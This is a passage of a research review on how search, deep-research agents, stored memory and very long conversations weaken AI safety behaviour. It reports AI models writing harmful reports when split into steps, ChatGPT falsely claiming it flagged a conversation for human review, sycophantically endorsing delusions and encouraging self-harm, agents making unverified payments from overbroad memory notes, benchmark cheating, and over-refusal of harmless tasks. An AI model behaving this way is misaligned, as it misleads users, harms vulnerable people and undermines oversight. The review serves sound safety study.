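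Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward favors queries that closely repeat the user's question, since these tend to find the answer. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose while the safety of forced searches fell. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO did, the reverse of Zhan and colleagues' result. The two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues forced a search and scored the queries, while Zhan and colleagues let the agent choose whether to search and scored the answers.

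Attackers can force a model to search, but an ordinary product can have a similar effect. If its software always searches before the model answers, the model can't refuse until after the search, even when no one has tried to bypass its safety training.

### Two ways to change the reward

Each study also tested a remedy. Zhan and colleagues mixed 12,204 harmful requests into the training questions and scored both the answer and the searches. Leaving out an overall scale and a formatting penalty, the reward for a harmful request was:

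reward = s + 0.01 × Σₜ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ v(qₜ)

Here s is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. Each query adds v, which is +1 if the query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe, and later queries count for less.

With PPO, this lowered the trained 7B agent's harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 0.2% without reducing its accuracy on factual questions. The 3B agent improved less, from 63.5% to 15.0%. Most of the gain came from scoring the answer, since the 7B agent's rate fell to 5.8% even without the query term.

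The 7B agent seems to have learned mainly to search less often when a request is harmful. It ran searches on 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% after ordinary training. That may well be the right behavior, but the accuracy tests used general factual questions, so they don't measure whether the agent also became too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous. The same judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts.

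Yang and colleagues' remedy needs no harmful training questions. Before training, they find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful queries from harmless ones. During training, they reduce the reward when the model's activity for a query points towards the harmful side. This brought the safety scores back to the original models' level with little loss of accuracy, but they tested it only against the same forced search that revealed the problem. The original level was also not very high. In a related test, the original Qwen model's queries averaged 36 out of 100 for safety.

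### Reports that the bare model would refuse

*Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a research agent would write reports on requests that its underlying model refuses. One request was for help deceiving a doctor to obtain a controlled drug. QwQ-32B refused it when asked directly, but wrote a detailed report when it ran inside WebThinker, an open-source research agent.

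The researchers then added the agent's features to QwQ-32B in stages and tested it on the StrongREJECT requests. In the table, compliance is the share of responses that a judge model did not count as refusals. The detail score also rewards responses that fulfill the user's aim and provide valuable technical knowledge.

| Set-up | Compliance | Detail score |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% | 0.01 |
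| With a role prompt | 16% | 1.70 |
| With a role prompt and web access | 19% | 1.99 |
| With a role prompt, web access and long demonstrations | 23% | 1.96 |
| Full agent | 42% | 2.31 |

Web access raised compliance by only three points once the model had a role. When Chen and colleagues removed retrieval from the full agent, compliance stayed about the same, but the detail score fell to 1.71. In this agent, retrieved text mostly added content, while the role and the division into steps did more to change compliance. This supports the suspicion that the instructions explain part of the loss in Yu and colleagues' agents. However, the evidence comes from one model, and Nawal and colleagues found that relevant pages raised harmfulness even when the instructions stayed the same.

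Dividing requests into steps had the largest effect in another test too. QwQ-32B complied with about 10% of the harmful questions when it received them alone, and with 13% to 22% when the prompt also gave it a role. When it received only the tasks that each role would perform, the rate rose to 51% to 76% and was highest for the writing role. Some of these tasks may have been harmless, or may have hidden the aim of the original request, so completing one isn't the same as answering the harmful question. Fu and colleagues had to construct this situation deliberately, but a system that splits up requests creates it routinely.

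The study's measures give different estimates of how large the problem is. One measure counts a response as compliance unless it contains a standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the agent built on Qwen2.5-72B complied with 77% of requests, but according to the judge, it complied with 10%.

The detail score also has problems, since GPT-5.4 alone scored 1.69 even though the judge counted all its responses as refusals. As an agent, it scored 1.99 and complied with 10% of requests. The rise in compliance from 0% to 10% is clearer evidence of harm than the 1.99 score that Chen and colleagues stress. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) also notes that existing measures don't properly capture how actionable a report is or how well it brings information together.

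As a remedy, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on QwQ-32B's internal activity to detect harmful content. It checks the output of each stage, and after six warnings the software stops the work and discards the draft. Compliance fell from 42% to 5% on StrongREJECT and from 35% to 4% on another set. They acknowledge that the system may also stop harmless research, but they didn't measure how often. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) proposes checks on the input, plan, research and report, along with a benchmark that counts the attacks these checks stop and the harmless requests they block.

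### Knowledge that training left out

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of added knowledge from that of greater willingness to help. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) come closer to doing so in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents that might teach facts relevant to biological weapons from the training data. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% to 9% of the documents.

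Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without reducing their knowledge of others. It also made the missing material hard to teach them, even with 10,000 steps of further training. But the filtered models could still use the same kind of information when it was in the context. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when they received the abstract.

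The models had no refusal training, so these results measure their ability to answer, not their willingness. The task was also easy because the researchers supplied the right abstract and the model only had to find the answer in it. A search agent would first have to find the paper, and a useful plan might require combining many papers.

A further treatment, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it did prevent the models from using the supplied information. But none of the models, with or without circuit breaking, withstood further training on the subject combined with an abstract containing the answer.

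Other researchers try to remove knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect removal can't prevent a model from using the same information when it appears in a prompt, so developers also need to filter content. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) gives a harmless example. After unlearning, a model could no longer give Stephen King's nickname, the "King of Horror", on its own, but it recovered the answer when it could search. A second round of training worked by changing the model's behavior, so that it stopped searching and answered with a meaningless word. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that an agent's stored memory can also restore removed knowledge.

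Some developers want models to be able to use removed knowledge when a user supplies it, and *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) proposes a form of unlearning that deliberately preserves this ability. O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible benefit for models that a company keeps on its own servers. The company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else. Filtering would keep that information out of the model itself, but the company would still have to decide who may supply it.

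### Evaluations run with browsing

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a report on the company's safety tests of its research agent, lists the risk that web research could lead to more detailed answers than the company's models would otherwise give. OpenAI tested the agent's abilities with and without browsing and concluded that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which counted as medium risk under the company's rules at the time.

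Browsing makes test scores harder to interpret because a model may find the answers online, which OpenAI calls contamination. This is a serious problem for tests of reasoning but matters less when the concern is access to dangerous information, since a malicious user doesn't care whether the model remembered a fact or looked it up. Even then, a score would be misleading if the model found a published answer key, because no such key exists for a real project.

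OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives more detail on biology. Many of its tests used a version of the model trained to help without refusing, so they measured ability rather than willingness to comply. Browsing somewhat improved results on unpublished questions about practical know-how, but the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

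SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the agent on ten very difficult biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. The sample was tiny, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favored the agent. The agent failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 usually had. These results suggest that search helps most when the answer is in the literature.

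For cybersecurity, OpenAI focused on results without browsing so that the agent couldn't look up solutions to public hacking challenges. Those results don't measure what search adds. The earlier card included a generous estimate that counted attempts in which the model may have found help online. Even by that estimate, no model reached the company's high-risk threshold.

More recent models are more capable overall. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with OpenAI's biological filters turned off, the model set new records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks and did well on tasks such as reproducing published biological AI tools. These findings cover each model's overall abilities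 and don't isolate the effect of browsing. A model that already knows more may gain less from looking things up, so the differences measured in 2025 may not apply to current models.

### Material that is already public

A common reply is that anyone with a search engine can already find what a search agent finds on the open web. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about their own results, arguing that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Anthropic applied a similar standard when it launched Claude Fable 5, describing the risk as serious help that malicious actors could not have obtained from other sources, such as search engines.

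The argument that the information is already public is convincing when the answer is on one easily found page. It is weaker when the information is scattered across obscure papers, because finding and combining them takes time and skill. Seven outside experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it might compress days of research into minutes, particularly for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. Another group of experts found that the model was good at synthesizing published work on creating new biological threats, but they did not find that it helped significantly more than existing resources with designing them.

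The reply also overlooks what the model contributes itself. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the full agent's detail score was 2.31, compared with 1.71 without retrieval and 0.01 for the model alone. Retrieval's share of the increase was therefore:

(2.31 − 1.71) / (2.31 − 0.01) ≈ 26%

Most of the increase did not depend on the web, though this is only a rough estimate because the score is unreliable. A search engine offers the same pages, but it doesn't plan the research, fill gaps from its own knowledge or write the report.

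To measure the extra help directly, researchers would have to give the same task to two groups of people, one with an ordinary search engine and one with a research agent, and compare how far each group got. The evaluations described here instead compare models with each other or ask experts for their opinions. They make it plausible that synthesis gives extra help, especially to people who can recognize the agent's mistakes, but they don't show how much.

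## Stored memory and user profiles

An assistant with persistent memory adds notes about the user from earlier conversations to its input, often on subjects unrelated to the current request. These notes are usually harmless in themselves, but in experiments they have made models more willing to help with harm in some cases and less willing in others. They have also made many models more likely to agree with the user.

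### How memories reach a new conversation

When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in 2024, the assistant mostly saved details that users asked it to remember. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a newer system that runs in the background and summarizes information from many past chats. Users can view and correct the summary. The system also updates old entries, so an entry about a planned trip to Singapore later says that the user has taken the trip.

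Saved notes are usually condensed versions of what the user said. The health assistant in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) stores shortened statements and checks new ones against old ones for conflicts and duplicates. Condensing can lose important facts. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant whose user had mentioned facts such as an allergy days earlier. The assistant recalled them 97% of the time with its full history, but at most 1% of the time after its memory was compressed. In 99% of the failures it asked the user for the information again, which is safer than inventing an answer.

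Memory can also lead an agent to treat its own proposals as settled when the user never accepted them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested two personal agents running a Qwen model and found that turning memory on raised the rate of this error by 14 percentage points in one agent and 11 in the other.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest way to load stored notes about a user, which many commercial assistants seem to use. The software puts all the notes into every new conversation, usually in the higher-ranking system message, where a note may carry more weight than the same words would in a chat. Other systems use a retriever to load only the few notes most similar to the user's new message.

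### Why the kind of note matters

A stated profession is a clue to why the user is asking, though the assistant usually can't verify it. A health disclosure changes how much an answer could harm the user, but it reveals little about their motive. A preference, such as wanting short answers, works as an instruction, but it is hard to know where it stops applying. A record of past conversations may include the assistant's own replies, which a model could treat as a precedent, much like the demonstrations in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

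### Harmful requests with and without memory

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave assistants the chat histories of ten invented users, about their routines, hobbies, work and plans. They then asked the same harmful questions with and without three retrieved memories. Both conditions used the same prompt template, so the instructions can't explain the difference. The table shows the share of harmful answers, with the range across five memory systems.

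| Model | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Guo and colleagues found that harmful answers became more common in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. They emphasize the relative increases, which ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%; the absolute increases ranged from 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful answers on self-harm rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%.

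Everyday histories like these probably added little knowledge that would help with a harmful request. Guo and colleagues think the histories made the requests look innocent, an effect they call intent legitimation. In one of their examples, an assistant that knew the user went hiking treated a harmful request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. To test the idea, they added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as depression or money trouble. GPT-4o then gave more harmful answers, mainly to requests related to that theme.

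They also added a reminder not to use personal information to justify a request, and took its success as evidence that intent legitimation was the main cause. That inference is weaker because, with one memory system, the reminder lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate to 19.6%, below its rate with no memory. The reminder must therefore have done more than undo the effect of the memories.

By contrast, Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found that models refused more harmful tasks when given personal information about the user. The tasks came from AgentHarm, the benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues padded with long text. Yildirim tested each task without a biography, with a short biography of an ordinary office worker, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 47.7% of harmful tasks without the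 biography, 56.8% with it and 61.9% with the added disclosure. GPT-5.2 refused 48.9%, 52.8% and 59.1%, respectively. The disclosure itself had a modest effect, and some of the differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

This added caution often extended to harmless tasks. With the biography and the disclosure of a mental health condition, Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate rose only from 94.3% to 95.5% on harmful tasks, but from 27.8% to 46.0% on harmless ones.

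DeepSeek-V3.2's safety behavior changed in opposite directions in the two studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The relevance of the stored text is a more likely reason. Guo and colleagues' retrievers picked memories related to the request, which could suggest an innocent reading of it, while Yildirim used the same biography for every task, and it rarely suggested such a reading. The studies also used different tasks and measures, since one counted harmful answers to questions and the other counted refusals by agents with tools.

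The amount of stored memory may also affect safety. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) filled agents' memories with increasing amounts of routine developer work, and violations became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform. Some of that work was closely related to handling credentials, so the amount of memory may not be the only cause.

### Agreement with the user and leakage between topics

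Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured it using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US students used a study chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models accounts of personal conflicts and checked whether their replies found any fault with the person asking.

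Adding a memory profile made from a participant's chats increased sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more sycophantic with the raw conversations but did not change significantly with the profile. Artificial conversations unrelated to any participant also increased sycophancy, by 15% for Llama and 9% for Gemini, so some of the effect may come from having any conversation in the context.

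Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher rates. They tested 18 models for sycophancy caused by stored beliefs and for leakage, in which a note about one part of a user's life affects an answer to which it is irrelevant. They also counted cases where a model failed to use a note that would have helped.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
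| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o's low leakage is less impressive because it also often ignored memories it should have used (last column). Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and almost never missed a helpful memory, so a model can keep leakage low without ignoring useful memories.

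These rates do not measure how often the failures happen in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three attempts at the leakage and sycophancy cases and counted a case as failed if any attempt failed. Llama 4 Maverick leaked in 32% of cases with one attempt and 59% with three. The judge was somewhat strict about leakage, flagging 25 of 52 sampled answers where a human annotator flagged 20. Still, swapping the notes between cases cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, which shows that particular notes caused most of it. Leakage can be only odd or irritating, so it is weaker evidence of danger than an answer that endorses a false belief about health or money.

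### Notes that are broader than the original request

Some of these problems start when the assistant writes the note. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had coding agents do minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. One resulting note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)."

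The original permission applied in one situation, c₀, but a note like this has lost that condition. Suppose that acting without a check is harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows the full permission exactly never does harm, while one that follows the shortened note does harm at this rate:

P(x ≠ c₀)

Here x is the next situation in which it acts. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

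The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as sending a large payment to an unverified account. With no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the needed check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. With raw transcripts, which preserve the original situation, the rates were still 10% to 60%. More careful notes would therefore help, but the agents also applied accurately recorded permissions to actions those permissions did not cover.

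These tests measure carelessness rather than refusal, because nobody in them asked for anything harmful. The same pattern affected judgment. After a user had asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of the errors in incorrect math solutions, up from 22.0%. After a user had complained of feedback that let errors through, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Memory can therefore make models too critical as well as too lenient. They may be applying a user's past wishes to tasks where those wishes aren't relevant.

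Strong models vary in how susceptible they are to stored notes. Claude Opus 4.8's cheating on a coding benchmark rose from 29% to 74% when it was given notes from ten sessions of legitimately updating outdated software tests. The same notes hardly affected Claude Fable 5.

### A question whose safe answer depends on the user

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) gives the example of someone asking how long a person can go without eating. For a healthy, curious user, a plain factual answer is fine. If a stored note mentions an eating disorder, the user could treat the same figure as a target. A safer reply would explain the danger, leave out the figure and suggest where to get help.

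Other notes should matter less. A nurse might reasonably get a more clinical answer, but nurses can have eating disorders too. A user who dislikes warnings can get a short reply that still mentions a danger specific to them. A note that the assistant helped plan a religious fast last spring is weak evidence of why the user is asking now. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes a related error, in which an assistant uses its own earlier reassurance to play down current symptoms.

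Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, rate advice by the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the safeguards. The first two criteria help distinguish better judgment from a loss of safety, because a memory is a good reason to change an answer if it changes the likelihood or severity of harm. An eating disorder does, but a hiking hobby hardly affects what someone could do with dangerous instructions, so giving them to a user because they hike is a loss of safety. A mental health condition is likewise a bad reason to refuse ordinary office tasks, since it doesn't make those tasks more harmful. Professions are harder to judge, since a true one may make misuse less likely but anyone can falsely claim one.

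### Whether models use what they know

In and colleagues tested 18 models with profiles that mentioned a medical condition or a criminal record, each paired with requests that would be risky for that user. On average, the models refused 18.6% of these requests, compared with 18.4% when the profile described someone such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. The two sets of requests differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but the average model seems to have made almost no use of the profile.

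Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, refusing 63.8% of the risky requests and 30.5% of the others. GPT-4o refused 31.9% and 20.0%, respectively. These results are direct evidence that a profile can make some models more careful where care is needed, but refusal is a crude measure of that care. For example, the benchmark treats helping someone with depression buy margarita ingredients as unsafe, which many people with depression would find insulting.

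Later studies scored the advice itself. Kempermann and colleagues had a model judge the safety of answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and money questions. The judge scored the same answers twice, first without and then with a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average score fell from 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). The drop reflects what the models had failed to take into account about the user. Including as many as five facts about the user in the question did not fully close the gap.

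Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar gap in real use. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had a model score 15,555 health conversations. The model rated about one in five as high-risk when it saw only the conversation itself. That share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the model also saw what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, and about one in four conversations that had seemed safe were now rated unsafe for that person. No clinicians checked the scores, and some of the conversations took place before ChatGPT had a memory. The study therefore shows how much a good memory could help, but it did not test whether ChatGPT's memory does help.

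A model may fail to warn a user about a risk even when the relevant information is in its stored memory. In an example from *Beyond Static Dialogues* (2026), the user's memories indicated a chronic back injury, but three models helped the user accept an invitation that would involve hours of standing, and none mentioned the risk.

An assistant with memory can also give advice at the wrong time. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated users who had a mental health crisis halfway through 60 sessions with a memory-equipped assistant. The assistant rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, but it often recommended steps before the user was ready for them, especially when recovery had stalled. It also frequently left out the follow-up and planning that clinicians expected.

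### Test profiles and real ones

Most of the profiles in these experiments are small and artificial. Pulipaka and colleagues used 4 to 16 invented notes per user, and Yildirim's longest biography has three sentences. Liang and colleagues loaded a note or transcript from scripted sessions. Min and colleagues, by contrast, built on chat histories donated by 22 people, who had a median of 364 sessions each.

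A large memory store could make an assistant more or less safe than a small one. A single note about confirmations may have less influence among hundreds of others, but the assistant may also overlook a note about an eating disorder. A large store also gives a retriever more chances to find something that makes a harmful request look innocent. Jain and colleagues used real chats, but only two weeks' worth, all from students. None of these studies compares how an assistant responds to harmful requests with and without a real profile built up over months or years.

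## Records of very long conversations with deployed assistants

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. It did so in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in crisis. The company published the statement after news that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had filed a lawsuit, according to Edwards (2025) in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

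OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI also conceded that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

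OpenAI said it was strengthening safeguards in long conversations and researching how to keep them working across separate conversations. It also planned to make GPT-5 better at bringing users back to reality and to make emergency services or a trusted person easier to reach. It has since launched a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

OpenAI's admission that safeguards can degrade in long conversations carries weight because the company has far more data on these conversations than outside researchers. But OpenAI didn't say how often safeguards fail or how long a conversation has to be. "Degrade" also isn't literal, because a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, though it can change how much the training influences the next answer.

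### The Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. It also encouraged him to build science-fiction devices and to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

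Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, got Brooks's permission to analyze the transcripts, which are more than a million words long. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks wanted to tell OpenAI about the episode, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When Brooks doubted this, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, it claimed that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

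ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. A user who believes such claims may not report the problem anywhere else. Brooks did write to OpenAI's support team, which first told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and then sent a general message about the chatbot's errors.

Adler also analyzed the transcripts with classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed and made public. According to *ChatGPT Delusions*, a news report on the analysis, he applied them to 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Because Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, these results don't mean that staff ignored live warnings. He told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the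 problem but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, so over nine-tenths of the transcript was the model's own writing. ChatGPT may have used its earlier replies as a guide to how to continue, as Grok did in some of Liu and colleagues' tests. We can't confirm this from the transcript, because ChatGPT was also unusually inclined to agree with users at the time, the subject invited grand claims, and stored memories may have played a part. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote and in what order, but to find out whether length was the cause, someone would have to repeat the conversation and change only its length.

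### Allegations in court

Other users and families have sued over similar complaints. Two legal organizations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the allegations included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. By February 2026, a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

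In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, arguing that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances, but did not respond to specific allegations. A complaint gives one side's account, and lawyers choose which messages to quote, so these filings are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaved over a whole conversation.

### Logs from 19 users

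Moore and colleagues collected much fuller records from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most exchanged with GPT-4o. A language model labeled each message for 28 behaviors, and its labels matched the majority human label in 78% of a test sample. Two researchers checked every message the model labeled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts.

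The researchers confirmed 69 messages with suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide. The chatbot discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the 82 messages with violent thoughts. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in the text and 33.3% in a chart.

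These rates can't be applied to other users, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also had no comparison group of people whose long conversations went well.

The effect of length is hard to isolate in these logs. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Long conversations would therefore contain more romantic talk even if length had no effect on the chatbot's behavior. Romantic talk may prolong conversations, or people who are already deeply involved may bring it up.

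The median conversation had 14 messages and the mean was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations account for much of the material. Some users also carried text from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new chats and kept revising it. Adler recommends nudging users to start fresh chats, but that would help less if they bring the old context along.

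### How common these conversations are

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers listed an affiliation with Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how far each conversation could distort the user's view of reality, and it rated 0.076% as severe, a level that includes confirming a delusion or providing made-up information. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

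The most common cause was the chatbot agreeing with what a user already believed. In one pattern, it confirmed claims of surveillance and persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges while the claims became more elaborate. Most groups of moderate and severe cases showed escalation. But the researchers looked for escalation only in conversations that had already gone wrong, so they don't know how often long conversations lead to this. They also examined each conversation separately, so they would miss harm that built up over several.

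Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations that users rated, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, since the people giving feedback may have changed as well as the models. Users gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on these ratings could reward the behavior.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't measure how often ChatGPT responded badly or show that it caused the users' distress. OpenAI also warns that small changes in method can greatly alter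 estimates of such rare events.

### The companies' tests of newer models

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. It based these conversations on real situations and chose them because they were likely to cause failures, but gave little other detail about them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A score above 95% can't rise by 50%, so the two announcements must rely on different tests or measures.

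The later update also addressed risks that emerge across separate chats. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time when a serious concern arises. These summaries are supplied text meant to make ChatGPT more careful. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, ChatGPT responded more safely with the summaries, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without them.

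In OpenAI's broader mental health results, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, automated grading put the updated GPT-5 at 92% compliance with the company's rules, up from 27% for the previous version, an 89% reduction in failures. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired responses. This suggests a more modest improvement, although the baselines differ.

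Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Anthropic also tests whether its models can correct course by having them continue real conversations that users shared as feedback.

### Replaying real conversations

Independent researchers have used the same replay method. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users. At each user message, the researchers gave the tested model the original conversation up to that point and scored its one reply. They then discarded the reply, so the next test continued from the original transcript. The table shows how often replies contained each behavior, in excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had shown that behavior.

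| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline. Most came from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o endorsed delusions far less often when the researchers ran it again. They had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt would usually look better. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's system instructions and memory, which may have contributed to the original behavior.

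GPT-5.4 is still a very large improvement over the rerun GPT-4o. But progress wasn't steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had endorsed delusions only 18.5% of the time. Progress also varied by company. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a separate test in which newer ChatGPT and Claude models again did better than Grok and Gemini.

Some failures came from treating the conversation as fiction. One Qwen model's reasoning often justified its replies as role-play or creative writing. This assumption is risky because one participant in the earlier study started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

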